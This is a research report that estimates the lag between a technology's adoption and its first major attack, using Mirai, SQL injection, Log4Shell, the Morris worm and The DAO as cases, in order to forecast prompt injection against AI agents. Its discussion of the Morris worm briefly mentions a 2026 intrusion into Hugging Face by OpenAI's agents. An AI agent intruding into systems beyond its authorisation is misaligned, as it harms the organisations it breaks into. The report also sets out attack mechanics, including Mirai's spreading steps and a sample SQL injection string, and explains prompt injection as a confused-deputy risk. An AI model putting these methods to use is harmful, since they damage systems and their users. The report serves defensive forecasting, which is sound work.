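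The Carna botnet began as a joke about trying the username and password "root" on random machines. Its anonymous creator calculated that one device checking ten addresses a second would find another unprotected device within an hour. If every new device joined the search, the number would double each hour and reach about 100,000 in 16.5 hours. *Internet Census 2012* describes how the creator used about 420,000 devices, mostly home routers and television boxes, to map the internet from March to December 2012.

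Carna is best seen as a very large proof of concept. It made no permanent changes and disappeared when a device restarted, but a security researcher quoted in SecurityWeek called the method "highly illegal in most countries". It also blocked remote logins to keep out Aidra, a malicious bot spreading to the same devices.

BASHLITE was built to flood websites with traffic, and by 2016 most of the devices it infected were cameras and recorders. Black Lotus Labs tracked more than 200 of its control servers. In July 2016 the median server controlled 74 devices, but the largest controlled nearly 120,000. The largest botnet alone therefore passed the threshold, shortly before Mirai did.

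### How Mirai spread and attacked

Mirai needed no software flaw at first. An infected device went through these steps:

1. It sent probes to random internet addresses, looking for devices that accepted Telnet, an old system for typing commands on a distant machine.
2. When a device answered, it tried ten logins picked at random from a list of 62.
3. If one worked, it sent the address and login to the attacker's report server.
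4. A separate program logged in, identified the type of processor and installed the matching version of Mirai.
5. The new copy hid itself, removed rival malware and closed the ports used for remote login.
6. It began its own search while waiting for orders from a control server. An order named a target, a method and a duration, and all the devices that received it sent traffic to the target at once.

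If a device used exactly one of the 62 logins, ten different guesses would find it only about 16% of the time. This low success rate hardly slowed Mirai's spread, because other infected devices soon tried the same address. Restarting a device removed the malware but left the password unchanged, so Mirai could infect it again.

### How large Mirai became

Antonakakis and colleagues measured Mirai from July 2016 to February 2017. Their main source was a block of 4.7 million monitored internet addresses that received Mirai's random probes. These probes were easy to recognise because each contained a number equal to the target's address, where normal software puts a random number. Chance alone would have produced about 86 such packets in the whole dataset, but the researchers found 116 billion.

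The researchers also scanned infected devices to identify the models, collected 1,028 copies of the malware and analysed the domain names of its control servers. The network company Akamai ran a program that imitated an infected device and recorded the attack commands. Akamai, Google and Dyn supplied IP addresses from attacks on systems they ran or protected.

Mirai began spreading on 1 August 2016. It infected about 11,000 devices in ten minutes and 64,500 in 20 hours, close to the speed Carna's operator had calculated four years earlier. By September it had 200,000 to 300,000 devices. It peaked at about 600,000 in late November, after a new version began exploiting a flaw in home routers, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February.

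Estimates of Mirai's size depend heavily on the counting method. Mirai probes came from 55.4 million addresses, a total inflated by home connections that often change address, so Antonakakis and colleagues counted only the devices that were scanning at the start of each hour. 360 Netlab's *A quick stats on the 608,083 Mirai IPs that hit our honeypots* (2016) doesn't confirm their peak of 600,000 devices, because it counts all addresses seen from August to mid-October and ends six weeks before the peak.

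On 21 September Mirai hit security journalist Brian Krebs's website with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times as much as in the average earlier attack on the site. About 96% of the attacking addresses in Akamai's sample matched devices that were sending Mirai probes. Attacks on the French hosting company OVH in the same week reached nearly 1,000 gigabits per second, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*.

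The attack on Dyn on 21 October affected far more people, because Dyn ran the DNS for many large websites. Users had trouble reaching sites including Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Only 71% of the attacking addresses were linked to Mirai, so other machines may have taken part. The attack commands Akamai recorded also included PlayStation servers as targets, and Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was targeting gaming services and disrupted the other sites by accident.

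### Why the large attacks came in 2016

Carna had found about 1.2 million vulnerable devices in 2012, so a lack of them can't explain the delay. Published code is a better explanation. BASHLITE's code leaked in early 2015, and others turned it into more than a dozen variants. Mirai's list of logins included most of BASHLITE's. According to IPVM's *Hacked DVRs Surge To 400,000*, 24% of the devices that the network company Level 3 identified as part of Mirai had also taken part in BASHLITE attacks.

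Mirai's author published its code on 30 September 2016, after the attacks on Krebs and OVH but before the one on Dyn. Antonakakis and colleagues later identified 33 separate groups of control servers, and the group used against Dyn differed from the one used against Krebs and OVH. The release therefore probably made the Dyn attack possible. Hydra's code had been public since 2008 without leading to a major incident, so publishing code isn't enough on its own.

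Attackers also need a way to earn money. "Booter" services sell attacks, often to people who want to knock an opponent's game server offline. Mirai's 15,194 recorded attacks in five months had similar targets, including many Minecraft servers. But booters existed years before Mirai, and about three-quarters of their attacks used amplification. In this method, the attacker sends small requests with a forged return address to badly configured servers, which send much larger replies to the victim.

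Amplification attacks don't require hijacked cameras, so booters may have had little reason to collect them. This would fit the theory that attackers keep using old methods while they remain profitable, although none of the studies of Mirai tested it. The Brazilian criminals could profit more directly from bank logins, and were using hijacked modems by May 2011, two months after the flaw became public.

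### The lag for connected devices

| Attack surface | Widespread adoption | First major incident | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home routers and modems | About 2004 | Brazilian modems, 2011 | 7 years |
| Cameras and recorders | About 2011 | BASHLITE, 2016 | 5 years |
| All connected devices | About 2004 | Brazilian modems, 2011 | 7 years |

The two kinds of device are easy to mix up, and doing so gives wrong intervals, such as 12 years from the adoption of routers to Mirai or zero years from the adoption of cameras to the Brazilian hijacking.

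Connected devices are best treated as one attack surface with a lag of seven years. Routers and cameras have the same weaknesses, and the same malware infects both. Attackers who turned to cameras could reuse what they had learned from routers, so listing the two separately would count the same history twice in a base rate.

The seven-year lag could easily be off by several years. If DroneBL's estimate for psyb0t is right, the lag is five years. Under the notice test, the first major incident would be Mirai, because the Dyn attack was a main story around the world, and the lag would be 12 years. If routers reached 1% of households in about 2001 and 25% in about 2007, the lag to the Brazilian hijacking is ten years from the first date and four years from the second.

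### Device botnets up to 2026

Mirai's code is still in use. Mirai and its descendants accounted for 46.5% of the network-level attack traffic that the internet company Cloudflare blocked in the third quarter of 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026). Newer malware still guesses passwords. TuxBot v3, which the security team Unit 42 analysed, tries 1,496 logins and contains exploits for more than 30 device families.

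Aisuru is the largest recent botnet, with an estimated one to four million devices, according to Yoachimik and Pacheco in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*. Its operators rented it out, as Mirai's imitators had done. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* records an attack of 31.4 terabits per second, about 50 times as large as the one on Krebs.

In early 2026 police dismantled Aisuru and three other large device botnets. Attacks above one terabit per second fell from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third. Cloudflare suggests the police action may have caused the drop, but the second quarter also came after it, so the timing fits a little poorly. A 21-country operation against more than 75,000 customers of booter services may also have contributed. New botnets, such as Dysphoria, have already appeared.

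### Security rules for devices

Governments began regulating device security after Mirai. Since January 2020, California has required connected devices that allow logins from outside the home network to have a unique password or make the owner set one. A British law in force since April 2024 bans default passwords that are shared or easy to guess, and makes sellers state how long a device will get security updates. The main duties under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, including providing updates, are due to apply from December 2027.

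Nobody has shown that these rules reduced the number of hijacked devices. Aisuru set its records after the first two took effect, but that doesn't prove they failed, because they cover only new products sold in those places, and people keep routers and cameras for many years. Password rules also can't stop attacks like the one in April 2025, when Aisuru's operators broke into a server that the router maker Totolink used to distribute updates and infected routers through it.

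Internet providers can act faster than device owners or lawmakers. Deutsche Telekom updated its customers' routers automatically soon after a version of Mirai disrupted them in November 2016. Telefónica's network in Colombia had more infected devices than any other network, but the number fell by 98.5% between September 2016 and February 2017. Antonakakis and colleagues take the drop as a sign that Telefónica stepped in.

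## SQL injection and Log4Shell

Attackers used default passwords to take control of most hijacked cameras, but SQL injection and Log4Shell required no password. In both, a program received ordinary text, such as a name in a web form, and ran part of it as a command. Prompt injection relies on the same error. SQL injection was a publicly known weakness in a new kind of website, while Log4Shell was a hidden flaw in established software, and this difference matters for the lag between adoption and the first major incident.

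### How text becomes a database command

Websites with customer accounts or a catalogue usually keep their data in a database and send it requests in a language called SQL. Suppose a library's website asks for a visitor's name and pastes the answer between two quotation marks in an SQL request. The first line below shows the request if the visitor types Ann, and the second shows it if the visitor types Ann' OR 'a'='a.

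```
SELECT title FROM loans WHERE name = 'Ann'
SELECT title FROM loans WHERE name = 'Ann' OR 'a'='a'
```

The first request returns Ann's loans. In the second, the quotation mark after "Ann" ends the name early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', every row meets the condition, and the visitor sees everybody's loans. Other injected text can change or delete data, or run programs on the server.

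The remedy is a parameterised query. The programmer writes the command in advance with a placeholder, as in "WHERE name = ?", and the website sends the visitor's text separately. The database then searches for a borrower named "Ann' OR 'a'='a" and finds nobody. Some programmers try to filter out dangerous characters instead, but attackers can often get around such filters, as CISA and the FBI warn in *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024).

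### The first warnings and the spread of web databases

The first public description of SQL injection is usually dated to 25 December 1998, when the hacker magazine Phrack published *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998). The article showed how visitors to a website could add their own commands to requests sent to Microsoft's database server. A colleague of rain.forest.puppy had already told Microsoft, which replied that this was not a problem. As a remedy, the article recommended passing visitors' text to the database as parameters.

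The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, stated in *In the Matter of Guess?, Inc., and Guess.com, Inc* (2003) that experts had warned about such weaknesses since at least 1997. A security organisation began offering free protective measures in 1998.

There are no good figures for how many websites used a database, so the adoption date has to be estimated from the software those sites ran on. According to the PHP project's *History of PHP*, about 1% of internet domains had PHP, a programming language for websites, in May 1998, and its third version reached about 10% of web servers at its peak, probably around 2000. Scott Clark's *Apache* (1998) reports that Microsoft's web server, which could also connect pages to a database, ran 21.75% of 2.2 million websites in April 1998. Many of these sites had no database, so a reasonable estimate is that 10% of websites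 had one by 1999, give or take two years.

Counts of PHP sites show how rough such dates are. *A brief history of PHP* (2001), in a January 2001 version of the PHP manual, extrapolates from Netcraft survey data to more than 5.1 million sites. Netcraft itself found only 1.8 million that September.

### The first large theft

The FTC dates the first reports of successful attacks on web applications to 2000. In March 2001 the FBI warned that criminals in Eastern Europe had stolen more than a million card numbers from US online businesses through known flaws in Microsoft's software. *NT ODBC Remote Compromise* describes one of these flaws, which let an outsider take over a web server by hiding instructions in a database request. The thefts could count as the first major incident, although the thieves also used other flaws. Microsoft could also fix this flaw with an update, but no vendor can do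 that for SQL injection in other companies' websites.

In February 2002 a young programmer named Jacks found that the fashion company Guess's online shop was open to SQL injection. Jacks counted more than 200,000 exposed card numbers, according to *FTC probes PetCo.com security hole* (2003). Guess had promised customers that it kept this information in an unreadable form. The FTC's complaint mentions no fraud, so this was closer to a proof of concept on a live website than a major incident.

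The FTC's *In the Matter of CardSystems Solutions, Inc* (2006) describes a theft from a company that handled card payments for more than 119,000 small and medium-sized merchants. One intrusion could therefore reach the customers of all of them. In September 2004, a hacker used SQL injection to install programs on the company's network. From November, these programs sent out the contents of cards' magnetic stripes every four days. In early 2005, banks began to discover several million dollars in purchases made with counterfeit cards.

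The hacker had access to up to 40 million card numbers, and the breach ended CardSystems as an independent company, according to Digital Transactions. News reports at the time put the number of records known to have been stolen at only about 200,000, which is still twice the threshold of 100,000 accounts. The case made headlines in June 2005, according to Out-Law, so it met the notice test in the same year as the numerical threshold.

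The theft from Heartland Payment Systems was larger. In August 2009 prosecutors charged Albert Gonzalez and two unnamed accomplices with stealing more than 130 million card numbers from Heartland, 7-Eleven, the supermarket chain Hannaford and others (U.S. Department of Justice, *Alleged International Hacker Indicted for Massive Attack on U.S. Retail and Banking Networks*). The SQL injection against Heartland happened on about 26 December 2007, according to SecurityFocus (2009), but the company did not announce the breach until January 2009. Heartland reported losses of $200 million (Courthouse News).

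| Event | It is the first major incident if | Lag from 1999 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Card thefts that the FBI reported in March 2001 | A flaw in Microsoft's own database software counts | 2 years |
| Guess, February 2002 | Exposed accounts count without a theft | 3 years |
| CardSystems, 2005 | Stolen accounts count | 6 years |
| Heartland, 2008 | Only documented losses of $10 million count | 9 years |

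The 2005 CardSystems breach is the best choice for the first major SQL injection incident, with a lag of six years. If 1% of websites used databases by about 1997 and 25% by about 2002, the lag is eight years from the 1% mark and three years from the 25% mark.

Phrack had printed working examples and Jacks needed only a web browser, so a lack of skill can't explain the wait. But thieves also needed a way to turn millions of card numbers into money. Online markets for stolen cards, such as CarderPlanet, opened in about 2001, and the trade was well organised by the time of the Heartland theft. One member of the gang sold American card numbers to wholesalers for about $10 each and European ones for about $50, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Russian Nationals Sentenced to Prison for Massive Data Breach Conspiracy*. Package registries had a similar history, in which an easy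 attack became common once it made money.

The lag may also be overstated because companies used to keep thefts secret. No US state required companies to tell people that their data had been stolen until California's law took effect in July 2003. A theft as large as the one from CardSystems could have happened in 2001 without leaving any public record.

### Why a known remedy did not end the attacks

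The maker of a shared program can fix a flaw once and send everyone an update, but SQL injection is mostly a mistake in code that companies write for themselves. Each programmer had to learn about it and check every place where a website used a visitor's text in a database query, because missing one could leave the whole database open.

Many programmers had never heard of SQL injection. In *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages* (2001), Litchfield called the weakness "all too common" and blamed ignorance. Early examples also taught the unsafe method. The sample code for PHP's predecessor in *History of PHP* puts a username directly into a database request. MySQL, a free database that many PHP sites used, did not support parameterised queries until 2004.

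Companies also had little reason to look for the mistake, since the cost of a theft fell largely on banks and cardholders. The FTC found that CardSystems, almost six years after the Phrack article, still had not used "simple, low-cost, and readily available defenses". Criminals later automated the search for victims. In 2008 the Asprox botnet used search engines to find vulnerable websites and SQL injection to add malicious links to their pages.

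By David C's account, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, about 11 years after web databases came into wide use. David C writes that SQL injection is now rare in websites and credits better defaults for the decline. Programmers increasingly used tools that produce parameterised queries automatically, so they could avoid the problem without knowing about it.

SQL injection is still a common flaw in other software. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it second, up from third the year before. MITRE, a US non-profit, ranks types of flaws by how often they appear in public vulnerability reports and how severe they are. David C is writing about websites, so the ranking doesn't contradict that account. Only four of the SQL injection flaws in MITRE's data were on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities.

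A single flaw can still do great damage if many companies use the same product. In 2023, more than 24 years after programmers learned how to prevent SQL injection, the criminal group Cl0p used it against MOVEit, a file-transfer program. The attacks affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people, according to a count by the security company Emsisoft cited in Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024).

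### How Log4Shell worked

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record events such as logins and errors. Log4Shell is a flaw in it. The main source on the flaw is the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government officials and industry experts.

When Log4j recorded a message containing an expression in a certain format, it looked up a value and put it in the expression's place. One kind of expression used JNDI, a Java system for finding data and objects by name, and could refer to any server on the internet. So an attacker could type an expression with the address of their own server into a program's username box. When the program recorded the failed login, Log4j contacted that server, and the reply could make the program download and run the attacker's code.

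An attacker could exploit Log4Shell without an account and without anyone clicking on anything. The flaw scored 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

### From a new feature to an emergency

A volunteer proposed the JNDI feature in July 2013, and the Log4j team accepted it on 18 July. The feature reached general users with version 2.0 in 2014. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that a reviewer with the right security experience could have spotted the danger, but the volunteers who ran the project lacked the resources for such a review.

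Researchers described the underlying technique years before anyone reported the flaw in Log4j. In August 2016, Alvaro Muñoz and Oleksandr Mirosh showed at the Black Hat security conference how attackers could use JNDI lookups to run their own code. The Board lists related work from 2015, 2017 and 2019, but found no sign that anyone had applied these ideas to Log4j before 24 November 2021. On that day, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud privately reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that maintains Log4j.

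Apache develops its software in public, so from 29 November anyone could watch its developers discuss a fix. On 9 December BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, posted a partly blacked-out screenshot of a working exploit. The Board thought BoundaryX, or someone connected to it, might have worked out the flaw from a test version of the fix, but could not confirm this. Apache released the finished fix on 10 December.

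The earliest known exploitation began on 1 December and lasted two days. The company that saw it thought it looked like a test of the Alibaba engineer's proof of concept, so there may have been no victim. The Board found no other exploitation before 9 December, even in classified information. After that, one company saw a surge in scans for the flaw within two hours.

| Clock starts at | Time until mass exploitation in December 2021 |
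| --- | --- |
| Log4j accepts the feature (July 2013) | 8 years |
| Widespread adoption of version 2 (about 2016, a rough guess) | 5 to 6 years |
| Conference talk (August 2016) | 5 years |
| Private report (24 November 2021) | About 2 weeks |
| Public disclosure (9 December 2021) | Hours |

Researchers reported four more flaws in Log4j by 28 December. This fits the familiarity effect in the study of honeymoon periods, where people learn from the first flaw where to look for the next.

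### How much harm Log4Shell did

Log4j was in so many programs that hundreds of millions of devices were estimated to be at risk. Programmers downloaded it 28.6 million times between August and November 2021, and almost 7,000 other open-source projects depended on it.

Five days after Log4Shell's disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare saw 400 attempts per second to exploit it. But the number of attempts is a poor measure of the number of victims, and some attempts came from researchers looking for vulnerable systems. Akamai attributed only about 57% of the activity it saw in the first week to known malicious sources.

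The documented harm is much smaller. Companies told the Board about several ransomware cases (in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment) and about attackers who mined cryptocurrency on victims' servers. The Mirai botnet and some state-backed groups also used the flaw. The Board knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and found that exploitation was lower than many experts had predicted.

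That finding is weaker than it sounds because nobody keeps a central record of such break-ins, many organisations don't record which flaw an intruder used, and the Board relied on companies that chose to cooperate. The Board also published its review only seven months after the disclosure, and expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer.

The cost of the response is easier to document. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. At an assumed $75 an hour, that is about $2.5 million, so five departments spending that much would pass the $10 million threshold if staff time counts as a loss. Log4Shell clearly passes the notice test, because CISA issued an emergency directive on 17 December and newspapers around the world covered it. It probably hit more than 100 organisations too, but the Board gives no count.

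### Why prompt injection is harder to fix

Programmers can completely fix SQL injection and Log4Shell by separating data from commands, which they cannot do in a language model. To fix Log4Shell, for example, Log4j's developers changed the program so that it no longer acted on expressions in log messages by default.

David C therefore recommends treating a model as a "confused deputy", a program with special powers that an outsider can trick into misusing them. The damage depends on what the model can do. One rule is that a model should have no more powers than the author of the text it is reading. For example, an agent should not be able to make payments while it reads emails from strangers. Ordinary software has to enforce the rule, because an attacker could trick the model into breaking it. The rule makes the agent less useful, so companies may be tempted to ignore it.

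The lack of a complete remedy probably affects how long attacks continue more than when they start. SQL injection had a remedy from the first day but still led to a major incident after six years, because few websites used it. Prompt injection was named in 2022, so attackers don't have to discover the weakness first, just as those who used SQL injection didn't.

### Whether Log4Shell belongs in the reference class

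The argument for including Log4Shell is that it outwardly resembles the other cases. A technology spread widely and went years without a major incident before a large one came. The JNDI feature also worked roughly as its designers intended, as Word macros did, and the conference talk had given attackers a strong hint five years earlier. A company deciding whether to trust a component with a clean record cares about the chance of a disaster, whatever the reason for the delay.

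But Log4Shell was an unnoticed defect in one program, whereas a new attack surface is visible to attackers as soon as it spreads. Attackers already knew about Java servers in 2013, and logging was even older. Once they learned of the flaw, they used it within hours. The eight years therefore measure how long it took someone to find the flaw, while the lag for web databases measures how long attackers took to exploit a weakness they could read about.

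Adding Log4j alone to the reference class would also mean choosing a case because of its outcome. Log4j was the 252nd most downloaded component in late 2021, so if it belongs in the class, the 251 more popular components do too. Most of them had no comparable incident and would be censored cases. Over eight years, the 252 components add up to about 2,000 component-years of use. Even if ten of them had had an incident like Log4Shell, the hazard rate would be only about 0.5% per component per year.

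Log4Shell should stay out of the main reference class. Its lag of five to six years after widespread adoption is close to the lags for macros, web databases and connected devices, so including it would hardly change the typical lag but would make the estimate look more certain than it is. Log4Shell is better evidence of how fast an incident can develop once a flaw in a widely shared component becomes public. AI agents also share components, and a latent flaw in a shared component could lead to mass attacks within days, regardless of how long attackers take to exploit prompt injection.

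## The Morris worm, smart contracts and technologies without a major incident

Writers on security return to Log4j, macros, cameras and web databases because each looked safe for years before a major incident. A list of such cases makes attackers look faster than they are by leaving out technologies without a major incident, and slower by leaving out technologies that attackers hit almost at once. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

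### Choosing cases without looking at the outcome

A fairer list needs to select technologies by a rule that ignores what attackers did. One option is to include every technology for which OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, keeps a list of the ten main risks. On its *Other Projects* page, OWASP names such lists for mobile apps, open-source packages, smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that hold and pay out money) and many others.

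The rule needs some exceptions. A few lists cover a type of mistake, such as poor privacy, rather than a technology whose adoption can be dated. The lists for language models have to be excluded because the base rate is meant for forecasting AI agents' first major incident. Drones, virtual-reality headsets and industrial control systems have lists but no clear date of widespread adoption. Akamai's *What Is OWASP?* mentions a list missing from the page, for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, but APIs are too varied to date as one technology.

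The rule keeps web databases, connected devices and package registries, and adds five technologies. Three of them can be dated quickly:

- **Mobile apps.** Phones with app stores reached 10% of American mobile users in about 2010. In March 2011 Google removed more than 50 malicious apps, known as DroidDream, that had reached about 260,000 devices.
- **Build systems**, which automatically test and package new versions of a program. Their adoption date is little more than a guess. In 2017 attackers tampered with the system that produced CCleaner, a program for tidying up PCs, and 2.27 million computers received the malicious version.
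- **Containers**, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. About 10% of organisations used them by 2016. In spring 2021 a criminal group called TeamTNT compromised nearly 50,000 internet addresses by attacking systems that manage containers, according to Trend Micro. That very probably means more than 100 organisations.

| Technology | Widespread adoption | First major incident | Lag |
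| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web databases | About 1999 | CardSystems, 2005 | 6 years |
| Connected devices | About 2004 | Brazilian modems, 2011 | 7 years |
| Mobile apps | About 2010 | DroidDream, 2011 | 1 year |
| Build systems | About 2010 | CCleaner, 2017 | 7 years |
| Package registries | About 2013 | ua-parser-js, 2021 | 8 years |
| Containers | About 2016 | TeamTNT, 2021 | 5 years |
| Smart contracts | About 2017 | The DAO, 2016 | −1 year |
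| Serverless functions | About 2018 | None known | More than 8 years |

The rule is not completely independent of outcomes, because people often write a list of risks in response to an attack. OWASP's smart contract list, for example, appeared years after the attack on The DAO. Its first list for websites came out in 2003, before the CardSystems theft, but that order is unusual. OWASP also dates only from 2001, so macros and browser plug-ins could not qualify. They are still informative, so it is sensible to calculate the base rate with and without them.

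A stricter rule would not obviously be better. OWASP classes its serverless list among projects "where ideas are still being proven", and its smart contract list among those whose web pages need updating. A rule that excluded both groups would remove the shortest lag in the table and the only censored case.

### The Morris worm

The early internet is another case that predates OWASP. On 1 January 1983 Arpanet, a research network funded by the US Defense Department, switched to TCP/IP, the rules that let separate networks exchange data. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm on the resulting internet. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* calls it the first major network-wide attack on computer systems.

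Morris wanted to gauge the size of the network, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) describes how his worm got into computers. It used a debugging feature of the mail program sendmail to run commands on distant computers, and it exploited a flaw in a program for looking up users. It also guessed passwords by trying people's names and a list of 432 words, and moved between computers that were set up to accept each other's users without a password.

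The worm contained a check to stop several copies from running on the same computer, but the check often failed. Copies accumulated and slowed the machines enough for their operators to notice. The worm destroyed no data.

The usual estimate is that the Morris worm infected 6,000 computers, or 10% of the internet. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, traces this figure to MIT, where about 10% of machines were infected. Someone then applied that percentage to all 60,000 computers on the internet, although the proportion of vulnerable machines differed at other sites. A Harvard researcher who questioned users estimated the total at 1,000 to 3,000, or about 1.7% to 5% of the internet. The threshold for a major incident is 5%, so only the top of that range meets it.

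The losses don't settle the matter. The same researcher estimated them at between $100,000 and $10 million. The lower figure must be too low, because two laboratories alone reported $172,500 to GAO. The worm passes the notice test because it made national news, and within two weeks the Defense Department's research agency had founded CERT, the emergency team that later tracked Melissa. CERT began with a handful of people and took years to build up.

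The Morris worm came almost six years after the switch to TCP/IP. The switch was closer to a release than to widespread adoption, since the network had only about 200 computers in 1982. The network probably reached 6,000 computers in 1986, a tenth of its size at the time of the worm. Measured from that point, the lag is about two years.

Attackers could have acted much sooner. Eichin and Rochlis report that several people told the University of California, Berkeley, which distributed the software, about the sendmail feature while the university was preparing a version released in 1983. More than a month after the worm, several other suppliers had still not released fixes.

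An accident like the Morris worm shows that an attack is possible and roughly how far it could spread, but it is much weaker evidence of when somebody will want to cause harm. Experts told GAO that a slightly improved worm could have erased files or altered them unnoticed for weeks, but no one released one. The intruders who broke into several internet sites later that month and in December used a different flaw, and apparently did little except leave themselves a way back in.

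The first deliberate attack that was clearly major may have come in early 1994, when CERT warned that intruders had captured login details for tens of thousands of systems. That was 11 years after the switch to TCP/IP and five years after the worm. The worm had made administrators more cautious, which may explain part of the five-year gap.

The Morris worm should stay out of the main reference class because Morris did not intend the scale of the damage. He did break into other people's computers on purpose, and a Cornell commission found that he had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences. The worm more closely matches harm that AI agents cause on their own, and the Foundation for American Innovation compares it with the 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

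### The DAO

Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts, launched on 30 July 2015. The DAO was an investment fund built as a smart contract on Ethereum. In spring 2016 it raised 12.7 million ether, Ethereum's currency, from 11,000 investors, according to bad.technology's *The DAO Hack*. This was worth about $150 million and was 14% of all ether. On 17 June an attacker began to drain the fund.

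In simplified form, the theft worked like this:

1. The attacker's own smart contract, with a balance of, say, 10 ether in the fund, asked to withdraw it.
2. The DAO sent the 10 ether before reducing the recorded balance to zero.
3. The arriving payment triggered code in the attacker's contract, which immediately asked for another withdrawal.
4. The DAO's records still showed a balance of 10 ether, so it paid again, and the cycle repeated.

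Reducing the balance before sending the money would have prevented this. Programmers had published warnings about the mistake roughly a week earlier, and on 12 June one of the people behind The DAO assured investors their money was safe.

The attacker took 3.6 million ether, worth about $60 million. BitMEX's *Revisiting "The DAO"* records that volunteers then used the same programming mistake to move another 8.1 million out of the attacker's reach. In total, the attacker and the volunteers removed about 92% of the fund.

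The theft was six times the $10 million threshold, although investors later got their money back. The stolen ether was stuck in an offshoot of the fund for about four weeks, and in July most of Ethereum's users agreed to rewrite the blockchain's records to reverse the theft. If that reversal disqualifies The DAO, the next candidate is the July 2017 theft of about $30 million in ether through a flaw in Parity, a digital wallet built from smart contracts.

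The attack on The DAO came less than 11 months after Ethereum's launch. The comparable lag for Word macros, from their release until the Concept virus passed the thresholds for a major incident, was seven years. Measured from widespread adoption, the lag for smart contracts is negative, because probably only a minority of even cryptocurrency owners took an interest in them until 2017.

Earlier attackers, such as the CardSystems thief, had to turn access into money. The DAO's attacker received ether directly, about $5,500 per investor, while Flashback earned about 1.4 cents a day per Mac. One successful attack was enough, so the attacker didn't need to infect thousands of machines. Anyone could also read the fund's code and see how much it held, so an attacker could estimate the reward before doing any work.

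Such a high revenue per victim should shorten the wait, as in the work-averse model. The same reasoning applies to any software that can make payments without a person's approval, including an AI agent with access to a bank account.

### Contactless cards

Contactless payment cards looked like a good example of a technology without a major incident. They probably reached 10% of cardholders worldwide around 2015, though Britain was several years ahead of most countries. A criminal with a hidden reader could in theory charge cards in a crowd, but no one reported large thefts by this method.

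Fraud totals make contactless cards look less secure than they are. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts British contactless fraud at £46.8 million for 2025, up 8% from 2024. That total includes payments by phone and combines many separate thefts. Much fraud in shops starts with someone stealing a card by distracting its owner or trapping it in a cash machine. A thief who taps a stolen card hasn't really attacked the contactless system, and if a year's petty thefts counted as one major incident, nearly every payment method would have had one.

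The real counterexample is malware used in Russia and based on NFCGate, a legitimate program that relays a contactless card's signal from one phone to another. Antoniuk's *Russian police bust bank-account hacking gang that used NFCGate-based malware* describes how criminals telephone a victim and talk them into installing what appears to be a bank's app. The app asks the victim to hold a card against the phone and type in the PIN, and the criminals can then withdraw the victim's money from a cash machine elsewhere.

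People first noticed these thefts in August 2024. By February 2025, at least 114,000 Android phones in Russia had malware based on NFCGate, according to figures from the security company F6 (www1.ru, 2025). Losses passed 432 million rubles, about $5.5 million, by June (www1.ru, *New SuperCard Malware Attacks Russian Bank Customers*, 2025). F6's total for the end of 2025 was at least 1.6 billion rubles, roughly $18 million (Antoniuk). The attacks therefore passed both the device and loss thresholds in 2025, about ten years after widespread adoption.

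The Russian thefts depend on a card that responds to any reader held close to it, though one could object that the attack surface was the Android phone or the victim's trust in a caller. Tricking the user doesn't rule out an incident, since Melissa also needed people to open an attachment. A stronger objection is that the totals combine thefts by several gangs using different versions of the malware. But Concept also caused many separate outbreaks, and MPack was used by many separate customers, so it is more consistent to count the Russian thefts too.

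All the large figures come from F6, which sells protection against such fraud, but other sources at least confirm that the method is common. The Bank of Russia names NFCGate in its account of fraud in 2025, and Kaspersky (2026) blocked 35,600 attacks of this type in the first four months of 2026, up from about 12,300 a year earlier.

In July 2024, a careful forecaster would have recorded contactless cards as a censored case, with about nine years at risk and no major incident yet, but the first one came seven months later.

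### Voice-assistant add-ons and serverless functions

Add-ons for voice assistants, which Amazon calls skills, let other companies offer games, news or shopping through a smart speaker. Ownership of these speakers passed 10% of American adults in about 2017, and enough owners had probably tried an add-on by 2018 to count that year as the date of adoption. In 2019 the German company Security Research Labs built add-ons that pretended to stop but went on listening, or asked users for their passwords, and both Amazon and Google approved them. Lentzsch and colleagues studied about 90,000 Amazon skills in 2021 and found no substantial real-world abuse of lookalike names, a trick that had worked well in package registries.

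The nearest thing to a counterexample is a Burger King television advertisement from April 2017, in which an actor asked Google's assistant about the Whopper and set off speakers in viewers' homes. It could have reached more than 100,000 devices, but it used the speaker's microphone rather than an add-on, and the speakers only read out part of an encyclopedia article.

Voice add-ons are therefore a censored case with about eight years at risk. Those years are weak evidence about how long attackers wait, because few people use add-ons for anything valuable. Google closed most of its own add-on system in 2023.

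Serverless functions are short programs that a cloud company runs on request, so the customer has no server to manage. Amazon introduced its version, Lambda, in November 2014, and about 10% of organisations probably used serverless functions by 2018. In 2022 the security company Cado described Denonia, malware built to mine cryptocurrency inside Lambda, but there is no sign that it spread widely.

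A larger campaign in 2024 comes closer to the thresholds. Extortionists collected passwords that companies had accidentally left in public files on some 110,000 web domains, then created Lambda functions in victims' accounts to search for more. The attackers got in through the exposed files and used Lambda only afterwards. With that campaign excluded, serverless functions have also had about eight years at risk without a major incident.

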